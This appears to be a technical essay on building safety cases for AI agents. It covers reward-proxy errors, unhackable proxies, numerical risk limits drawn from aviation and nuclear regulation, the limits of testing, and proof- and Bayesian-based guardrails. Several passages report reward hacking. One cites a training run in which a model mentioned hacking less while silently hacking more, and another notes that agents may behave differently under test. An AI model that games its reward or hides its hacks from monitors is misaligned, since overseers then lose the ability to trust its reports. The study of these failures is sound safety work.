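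Low average error does give a guarantee if the data cover everything and the error is low enough. If every combination of situation and action makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, an error of $d$ on any one of them adds at least $pd$ to the average. An average error of at most $pd$ therefore rules out any single error above $d$, and the earlier bound applies. In the alarm example, $p$ is 0.001, so guaranteeing that no error exceeds $d = 0.01$ requires an average error of at most 0.00001. With a million equally common combinations, the average error must be at most 0.00000001.

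The theorem proves that a harmful reward function with low average error exists, not that training will produce it. Learned rewards often generalise sensibly to cases that were rare in training. But an optimiser favours actions that score well, including those scored highly by mistake, so a safety case can't rely on the errors being random.

### Proxies that cannot be gamed

Some proxies avoid the problem even though they leave things out. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the intended reward. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the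 other two rooms.

The first proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on nine days out of ten, averages 0.9 on both the proxy and the intended reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the intended reward, so the proxy wrongly ranks it below the first robot. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can mix their actions freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

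They also prove that considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help. Unless the proxy orders these policies correctly or one of the rewards is trivial among them, the proxy ranks some pair of them wrongly, so further training could raise the proxy reward while lowering the intended one. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Pan and others in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments, the intended reward rose at first, then collapsed as the proxy reward kept rising.

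This definition is stricter than a safety case needs, because it counts a wrong ranking even if the difference is tiny. If the proxy and intended rewards never differ by more than $d$, choosing the policy with the higher proxy score can lower the score on the intended goal by at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring wrong rankings when the difference is below some threshold. They also point out that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

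Another option is to restrict the agent to a finite list of policies, because at least one useful unhackable proxy then always exists. But to recognise that proxy, the developer would have to know how the intended reward ranks the policies on the list, and could then pick the best policy directly. The paper recommends using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

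### Checking the policies that matter

Validation can work because the comparison depends on the proxy's errors on only two policies. Write $\Delta(\pi) = J_{\hat{R}}(\pi) - J_R(\pi)$ for the amount by which the proxy overrates a policy. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a comparator $\pi_c$,

$$J_R(\pi_c) - J_R(\pi) = \big[J_{\hat{R}}(\pi_c) - J_{\hat{R}}(\pi)\big] + \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi_c).$$

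A developer can run both policies, have experts judge samples of what each does, and estimate the two corrections from those judgments. In the alarm example, the first few samples of the trained agent would show it silencing alarms. The training data does not need to cover every situation, because the experts look at the situations the agent enters. But nobody can run the best possible policy, so its correction remains unknown. A comparison with an existing system is therefore easier to carry over from the proxy to the intended goal than a claim of near-optimality.

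Several recent theoretical papers also use an existing policy as the baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as doing worse than a base policy on the true reward, so a driving agent is hacking if it does worse than typical human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy on a repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. For language models, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the true reward falls further below the ideal as the proxy's error grows and as developers weaken the penalty that keeps the model close to its base version. Combining several reward models reduces this shortfall.

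*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives a condition for learning to pick good responses when the reward is unknown. The class of possible intended rewards must have a finite "alignment dimension", which measures how many independent preferences the class allows. If the dimension is infinite, no finite set of examples is enough, because there are always cases about which the examples carry no information. A developer who relies on learned preferences therefore also has to argue that the intended goal belongs to a class with finite alignment dimension.

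### A training run in which the proxy improved

Expert checks fail if the agent learns to hide what the experts are looking for. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), whose figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small example. To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing training run that had put direct pressure on that reasoning. During training, the model used terms related to reward hacking 61 per cent less often, but features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

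The last two figures are shares of the hacks, not of all tasks. Suppose a batch of tasks contained 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open. If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, the same batch would contain 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about 10 per cent. A developer who monitored only the model's vocabulary would have reported a 61 per cent improvement while the behaviour got worse.

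Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run. This comparison concerns what the model wrote, so it doesn't establish that the pressure also caused the extra hacking, which reinforcement learning might have produced anyway. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't estimate how often Gemini 4 Argon takes shortcuts. Still, they give a safety reviewer reason to ask whether training put pressure on the signal that the developer now offers as evidence.

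Reward hacking may be becoming less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, measured rates of cheating include only the cases that testers recognise.

### How much information the intended goal takes

Developers could try to close the gap by specifying the intended goal more fully, but two papers from 2026 argue that this can be prohibitively expensive. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation. There are $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ goals, each of which assigns a value to every state of its task. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their expectations for each goal differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$. Nayebi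 proves that in the worst case any method needs on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\tau)$$

bits of communication, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of goals doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

A separate bound covers agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling them. Suppose two agents' beliefs differ only about a rare event, and are a distance $\nu$ apart. The agents may need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before they can start to settle the difference. Nayebi constructs a "needle in a haystack" case in which $\nu$ shrinks exponentially with the number of states $D$, so the number of samples needed grows like $e^D$. With 50 states, $e^{50}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

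Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The bound shows only that finding a sufficiently rare disagreement takes a great many samples, and an ordinary task with 50 states need not contain a disagreement that rare. The bound also applies only to one family of sampling methods, and a method that exploited the structure of the task might avoid it. An event that rare also adds almost nothing to the expected harm unless it is enormously harmful or the agent steers towards it, which an optimiser might do if the proxy scored it too highly.

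Nayebi also calculates that two such agents could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even with one goal and a loose tolerance. This figure comes from an upper bound on the steps that one particular method needs, so a better method might need fewer.

Nayebi responds to the objection that real people and AI systems are not ideal reasoners by arguing that the first bound holds even for ideal reasoners, and so for weaker ones too. A more practical objection is that much of the information may be easy to obtain. A language model's initial training on perhaps 30 trillion tokens of text supplies something like $10^{15}$ bits, many of them about what people value. The developer might then need only a short further instruction to select the right goal. The bound still applies to the total, but the extra information needed for alignment could be modest.

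*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the information needed to specify a safe proxy. Its lower bound on that information grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes a contingency plan must include. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. The agent can't be sure of reaching any particular outcome, so the plan might have to list millions or billions. The first version of the theorem assumes that the reward for one outcome carries no information about the reward for another. This is unrealistic, since a rule such as "never delete the backups" applies to countless futures. The paper argues that this kind of generalisation is still unlikely to reduce the information needed by enough.

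Nayebi recommends giving up on uniform coverage and concentrating on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety. Suppose engineers at the plant can show that only work on pressurised lines could cause a serious accident, and an interlock limits the agent to 2,000 such jobs a year. The proxy then has to be accurate only on those jobs. Its error on each job can be as large as one in 40,000, instead of one in twenty million, and still keep the extra term $2dn$ within the limit of 0.1 accidents a year.

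## Setting an absolute limit and finding out whether evidence can reach it

The plant's limit of 0.1 serious accidents a year has so far been an assumption. In a real safety case, somebody has to choose and defend such a number, and the developer then has to find evidence that the system stays below it. Civil aviation and nuclear power have had numerical limits for decades, but both industries have struggled to show that complex software meets them.

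### Choosing the unit

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, list several ways to express a limit. A failure rate over time suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous. A probability of failure on demand suits a system that acts only in an emergency, such as one that shuts down a reactor. For flight controls, a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

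The maintenance agent takes a million actions a year, so its yearly limit is equivalent to one accident in ten million actions. If the operator gives the agent more work, the limit per action will allow more accidents a year than the yearly limit does.

A system can also meet a limit on risk to each individual and still exceed a limit on risk to society. Suppose an AI product adds one chance in ten million to each user's yearly risk of death. Each user has little reason to worry, but if a billion people use the product, about 100 of them will die from it each year. A regulator who cares about that total needs a second limit, for society as a whole.

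### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known numerical limit comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets a limit for each "failure condition", a way the aircraft's systems can fail. The limit depends on how bad the result would be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
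| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

British regulators worked out the last figure for Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than this, so all its catastrophic system failures together had to stay below one in ten million hours. Checking that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 such failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

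$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The derivation starts from the accident rate at the time. The other two numbers are a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable safety record.

The number is also less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. If the aircraft had 100 failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average in that time. A limit on each failure condition therefore limits the total only if the number of conditions is known.

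The FAA doesn't accept the number by itself. With a few narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable engineers think it is. Manufacturers must also justify their assumptions and data, and a favourable calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### A thousandth of other risks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its limits by comparison with the risks of ordinary life. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces how this happened. In 1979, soon after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to consider numerical goals. The commission adopted its final policy in 1986, with two objectives:

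- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the first objective allows a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million. This limit is absolute, even though it was derived from a comparison, because it doesn't depend on how safe rival power stations are.

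Competing technologies influenced the choice of limits. The 1986 policy also has a general goal that the risks to society should be "comparable to or less than" those of other viable ways to generate electricity. In 1980 the advisory committee had proposed pairs of numbers, each with an upper limit that no reactor could exceed and a lower goal to aim for. For every ten billion kilowatt-hours, the upper limit was 10 delayed cancer deaths and the goal was fewer than 2. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people to generate the same amount of electricity, so its upper limit for nuclear power equalled the low end of its estimate for coal.

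The commission said in 1986 that the goals were not meant to be the sole basis for licensing a plant, and it has still not made them binding. In 2026 it completed Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, the commission changed its proposal on health objectives before issuing the final rule. *Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, criticises the rule for referring to the objectives without codifying them and for never defining a single standard of "safe enough". Applicants have to propose and defend their own measures of risk.

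Part 53 keeps a fixed radiation limit. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports a dose limit of 25 rem at set boundaries around the plant for the accidents designers must plan for. Engineers can calculate the dose from a specified accident much more confidently than the probability of every accident.

### How much testing a small limit needs

Suppose a system has a constant probability $p$ of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still plausible after $n$ perfect trials, statisticians commonly look for the value that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

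$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is about $3/n$. To support the aviation figure, a single aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure. The maintenance agent would need 30 million actions without a serious accident, or 30 years at the plant. One accident would raise the requirement to about 47 million actions.

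Testing is much better at exposing a bad system than at showing that a system is safe. The agent that causes 5.2 accidents a year would probably have one within the first few months.

Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time. If 1,000 plants installed the agent, they would complete 30 million actions in 11 days. But if its true accident rate were 5.2 per million actions, they would also have about 156 serious accidents in that time. Real use can provide the evidence, but only by exposing people to the risk that the safety case was supposed to rule out beforehand.

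Simulation avoids those accidents. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noting that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers can recognise a failure. An AI agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

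Starting from a different view of probability doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. If the observer begins with no useful knowledge and sees $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

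### Fixing faults and adding backups

Developers usually correct faults as they find them, so they might hope to extrapolate from the improvement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, tried this on data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed the first six bugs. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. But the later bugs would show up so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

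This calculation optimistically assumes that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can also introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm it does, and the only direct way to rule this out is another long run without failure. Retraining an AI model changes far more of the system than a typical bug fix does, so earlier test results may be even less informative about the new version.

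Engineers have long made reliable hardware out of unreliable parts by adding backups. How much this helps with software depends on whether the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on every answer. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together in about 3 runs in a trillion ($3p^2$, where $p$ is one in a million). At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1 per cent.

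John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested the assumption by collecting 27 versions of a program and running them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate teams can make the same mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, another is more likely to fail too. To show directly that joint failures are rare enough, the developer would need a test as long as the one the backups were meant to avoid. The same worry applies to an AI monitor trained on much the same data as the agent it watches.

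### What industries use instead

Aviation relies heavily on "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing down requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The FAA allows this for complex systems because nobody could test all their possible states. The aircraft software standards that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical limit on software errors because the available methods could not support one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing, but with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

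Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to demanding a very low probability of failure and then certifying the system by some other, insufficient method. They calculate that a good process is only weak evidence of a good product. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still about 8 per cent. Aviation's defenders can point to its excellent record, but designers of new aircraft change a trusted design in small steps, while developers of frontier AI models often make much bigger changes.

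Littlewood and Strigini also discuss avoiding the problem by designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time, nobody could claim that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Littlewood and Strigini warn that it is hard to predict how a computer's failures will affect complex surroundings. A cautious designer may therefore overstate how reliable the computer has to be, which leads back to the original problem.

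The maintenance agent's surroundings may be simple enough for this approach. Suppose tests show that the agent requests a dangerous action at most once in 10,000 actions, and that a mechanical interlock fails to block such a request at most once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through at most once in ten million actions, which is the limit. Under the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes only 30,000 failure-free trials of the agent and 3,000 of the interlock, instead of 30 million of the whole system. But if the agent's dangerous requests tend to come when the interlock's sensor is faulty, the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000, a thousand times the limit. A simple mechanical device is a better safeguard than a second AI model because engineers can examine how it fails.

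In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that their basic message still held, although requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for its predecessor 20 years earlier. They also explained that the ceiling on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, correcting readers who thought they had set a universal one. The ceiling is much higher for a few lines of code in a shutdown device than for an air traffic control network.

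### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof might show that a system meets an absolute limit when testing can't. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and others set out a plan for proving absolute bounds on the harm from an AI system. The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with certainty or with at least a stated probability.

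For the maintenance agent, the world model would describe pipes, pressures, valves and the people nearby, and the specification might forbid any state in which a person stands beside a pipe pressurized above a certain level. Such a proof would cover rare situations that tests would probably miss. It would also establish $H(\pi) \le L$ directly, without a comparator.

But the bound holds only inside the world model. Littlewood and Strigini had made this point about proofs of software in 1993, because a proof concerns a formal description of the product and not the product in the real world. They recommend estimating the probability that an assumption is false and, to be conservative, treating the system as if it fails whenever that happens. If $b$ is the proved bound on the probability of an accident and $q$ is the probability that the model or specification is wrong in some important way,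 then

$$P(\text{accident}) \le b + q.$$

With $b$ at one in a billion and $q$ at 1 per cent, the total is still about 1 per cent. A better proof would barely reduce it, so the developer would have to work on the world model.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the plan fails for the most worrying threats because nobody can model a human body or a city in enough detail, or measure its current state well enough, to prove that an action will not hurt anyone. Supporters can reply that a model needn't be detailed if it is conservative. For example, a model that overstates how far a leak could spread is wrong but safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a range of world models and proofs, with weaker guarantees at the lower end. The reply is convincing for a pressurised pipe, where engineers know which errors are on the safe side, but much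 less so for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

Since 2025, AI systems have become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the verifier now looks like the easiest of the three parts. The world model and specification have not become easier at the same pace. The approach is therefore closest to practical use for software and for machines whose physics is well understood.

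### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bound on the probability of harm that doesn't depend on one correct world model. A guardrail separate from the agent keeps many theories of how the world works and weights each by how well it has explained the data so far. Before the agent acts, the guardrail looks for a plausible, pessimistic theory and blocks the action if harm is too likely under that theory.

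The argument rests on a fact about Bayesian learning. Suppose the true theory starts with weight $w$. If the data really come from that theory, rival theories rarely predict them much better than it does. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below $\delta w$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory is always among those with weight $\delta w$ or more, and

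$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\tau \,:\, \text{weight}(\tau) \ge \delta w} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

The guardrail only has to be cautious enough for the worst theory that is still plausible, so nobody needs to know which theory is true.

With $w = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the guardrail must include every theory with a weight of at least 0.0001. Suppose that, under a theory with a weight of 0.0002, a certain valve is cracked and opening it has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident. The guardrail has to block the action, even though the valve is almost certainly sound. It might block so many actions that the agent becomes useless. The allowance for failure also adds risk. If the guarantee failed with a probability of 1 per cent, and the agent then caused 5.2 accidents a year, this alone would add 0.052 to the expected number, more than half the plant's limit.

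The larger difficulty is that the guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list from the start and the developer knows a lower bound on its weight. Littlewood and Strigini found much the same problem with testing, where a strong conclusion needs a strong prior belief. Bengio and colleagues treat building a working guardrail from this guarantee as an open problem, because calculating the weights exactly is infeasible for any rich set of theories, and somebody still has to define harm.

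Bengio has since made this idea part of a larger programme. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and others proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it and could serve as a guardrail for an agent. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to build it. The guarantee would apply to such a system only to the extent that its learned probabilities approximate the exact ones.

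### Risk thresholds for AI

Other researchers have asked what the limit for AI should be, whether or not anyone can yet prove that a system meets it. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. A risk threshold addresses what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions.

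That is sensible for now, but somebody still has to show that a model below the capability threshold also stays below the risk threshold. Whether it does depends on how many people would misuse the capability, how well the safeguards work and how much harm would follow.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Developers who sign it must define in advance which levels of systemic risk they will accept. They must describe these levels by what a model can do, and may add numerical estimates of risk. The code doesn't set a common limit. If a company describes a risk only in words such as "very low", reviewers have no value of $L$ to check.

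*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how far the evidence is from the limits people have in mind. Max Tegmark, a co-author, has urged AI companies to calculate the probability that they lose control of a highly advanced system, as the physicist Arthur Compton did for the chance of the first atomic bomb test setting off a runaway reaction. Compton accepted a chance of slightly less than one in three million. The paper measured how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one in four games. With a fixed and fairly large gap in ability, the success rate ranged from about 9 to 52 per cent. Games are a poor guide to the real probability of losing control, but nobody has better data that would support a figure in the millionths.

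### Whether a risk can be acceptable in itself

The most serious objection to absolute limits is that whether a risk is acceptable depends on what else is available. *Acceptable Risk* (1981), a book by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues that grew out of work for the NRC, argues that people accept options rather than risks, and that each option comes with a risk along with its costs and benefits. Somebody who takes a dangerous job because there is no other work has not shown that the danger is acceptable in general.

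A fixed limit can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the plant's human crew caused 0.3 serious accidents a year, and a new agent would cause 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, the regulator would reject the agent and keep the crew, resulting in one extra accident every ten years. The limit can also be too lenient. An agent that causes 0.09 accidents a year would pass, even if a cheap interlock could reduce that to 0.01. Fischhoff and colleagues also criticised deriving limits from the risks people accepted in the past, since those risks may have been too high, or worth taking only for benefits that the new technology doesn't offer. The Concorde figure and the NRC's 0.1 per cent are both based on existing risks.

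Defenders of limits can accept most of this. A regulator can use a limit to decide which options are allowed, and then choose among those on cost and benefit. Not deploying the system is always one of the options. In the original example, the agent causes 5.2 accidents a year, its leading rival causes 9, and the human crew causes 0.08. Someone who compares only the two agents will choose the first. A limit of 0.1 rules out both agents, so the plant keeps its human crew.

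Fischhoff and colleagues would reach the same answer if the crew were on the list of options. In practice, much depends on who writes the list. A developer has an interest in leaving out "do nothing" or making it look worse than it is. If a regulator sets the limit beforehand, after weighing the alternatives as the NRC did with coal, the developer can't make a dangerous system acceptable by comparing it with something worse.

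This defence fails if every option exceeds the limit, including doing nothing. If the crew causes 0.3 accidents a year and a hospital depends on the plant's oxygen, closing the plant may do more harm than running it. Someone must then choose the least bad option, and no safety case can truthfully claim that this option meets the limit. For systems that can't yet meet a strict requirement, Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting a less stringent one, at least at first, and openly treating this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. The alternative is to claim more than the technical evidence can prove.

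## Deriving a limit on harm from low regret when single mistakes are small

A developer who can neither test the maintenance agent for 30 years nor prove a bound on its accidents may still be able to show that the agent does nearly as well as some comparator. That claim can imply a limit on harm, but only with further premises about the comparator, the score and how much harm a single decision can do.

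### From a score to a limit on harm

Suppose the agent's utility is its expected benefit $B$ minus its expected harm $H$, with a weight $w$ for the amount of benefit that one unit of harm cancels:

$$U(\pi) = B(\pi) - wH(\pi).$$

If the policy $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the comparator $\pi_c$ in utility, then

$$B(\pi) - wH(\pi) \ge B(\pi_c) - wH(\pi_c) - \varepsilon,$$

and rearranging gives

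$$H(\pi) \le H(\pi_c) + \frac{B(\pi) - B(\pi_c) + \varepsilon}{w}.$$

The harm is at most the comparator's harm, plus the agent's extra benefit and its permitted shortfall, both converted into harm at the rate $w$. To meet a limit $L$, the developer has to show that this whole sum is at most $L$, so a small $\varepsilon$ is not enough by itself.

The limit on the agent's harm includes the comparator's own harm, which better training of the agent cannot reduce. In the earlier scoring example, each action earned one point and each accident lost 1,000. Under the inequality, an agent that does as much work as the best policy could have up to 5 accidents with no shortfall, and up to about 15 with a shortfall of 1 per cent.

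Suppose the developer therefore chooses a more cautious comparator, which refuses the riskiest jobs, completes 900,000 actions a year and causes 0.05 accidents. The agent still does all 1,000,000 actions, so its extra benefit is 100,000 points. Even with $\varepsilon = 0$, the inequality now allows about 100 accidents. An agent could actually cause that many and still satisfy the inequality, because by the developer's measure it would score 900,000, more than the cautious policy's 899,950. The developer can prevent this by giving no credit for work beyond 900,000 actions, so that extra output cannot offset accidents.

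With the benefit capped in this way, the agent meets the limit of 0.1 accidents if $\varepsilon/w$ is at most 0.05. At a weight of 1,000, that allows a shortfall of 50 points out of about 900,000. Raising the weight to a million would allow a shortfall of 50,000 points, but it would also widen the range of possible scores, and guarantees on $\varepsilon$ usually loosen as that range grows. If $\varepsilon$ doubles whenever $w$ does, the limit on harm does not change. The inequality puts no limit on any harm that the score leaves out, because that harm has a weight of zero.

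The developer has to get the value of $\varepsilon$ from a theorem about how the system learns, because running both policies and comparing their scores isn't enough. Fifty points is equivalent to a twentieth of an accident, so measuring a difference that small means counting very rare accidents, which the argument was meant to avoid.

### Excess risk and total risk

Learning theorists make the same division, though by "risk" they mean expected loss. The risk of a learned policy is the risk of the best policy in its class $\Pi$ plus the excess:

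$$\text{risk}(\pi) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi} \text{risk}(\pi') + \Big[\text{risk}(\pi) - \min_{\pi' \in \Pi} \text{risk}(\pi')\Big].$$

More data and better training reduce the excess risk (the part in brackets). They don't reduce the other term, which falls only if the developer finds a better class of policies or an easier task. A safety limit applies to the total risk, but theorems about low regret concern only the excess.

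A standard result that Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, cite for comparison shows how the two parts behave. If the best rule in a class gets $m$ yes-or-no answers wrong, a good learner gets at most about

$$m + \sqrt{md} + d$$

wrong, ignoring constants, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class. Let $d$ be 100, and suppose the best rule errs on 1 per cent of questions. Over a million questions, the learner makes up to 11,100 mistakes, of which 1,100 are excess. Over 100 million questions, its error rate falls from 1.11 to 1.01 per cent. However long it learns, the guarantee never drops below 1 per cent.

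### Christiano's low-stakes condition

*Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes a setting in which low regret might be enough to limit harm. The stakes are low when no small group of decisions matters much by itself. Developers keep collecting data and retraining, so if the system starts to behave badly, retraining changes it before it does much damage. This works only if the system cannot quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from the people in charge.

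The comparator is an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at decision $t$ and the aligned model makes every later decision. Three quantities then determine the bound:

- $r$ is the most that $U_t$ can differ between two outputs, so it is the most that one decision can cost.
- $k$ is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions.
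- $T$ is the total number of decisions.

Christiano's goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of the aligned model's by no more than the order of

$$r k \sqrt{T}.$$

We can derive this by starting with the aligned model making all the decisions, then handing them over to the real system one at a time, from the earliest to the latest. Handing over decision $t$ lowers utility by $U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)$, where $y^*_t$ is the aligned model's output and $y_t$ the system's. The total regret is the sum of these losses. Each is at most $r$, so the sum can't exceed $rT$ even if the system learns nothing.

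Learning replaces $T$ with $\sqrt{T}$ in the bound. A learner that adjusts itself in steps of size $\eta$ loses roughly $1/\eta$ from its slow start and $\eta T$ from overreacting to individual cases. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, both losses are about $\sqrt{T}$. For convex problems, theorists have proved a bound of this kind for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, as Christiano acknowledges, but he argues informally that a similar bound should hold relative to the best model that training can find.

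Suppose $k$ is 100 and $T$ is 1,000,000, so $k\sqrt{T}$ is 100,000. Let $V$ be the total value at stake, and ignore constants.

| Most that one decision can cost | Most that 100 decisions can cost | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth of $V$ | 0.01 per cent of $V$ | 10 per cent of $V$ |
| One thousandth of $V$ | 10 per cent of $V$ | 100 times $V$ |

A bound of 10 per cent of $V$ may be useful, but one of 100 times $V$ is worthless because $V$ is already the most the system can lose.

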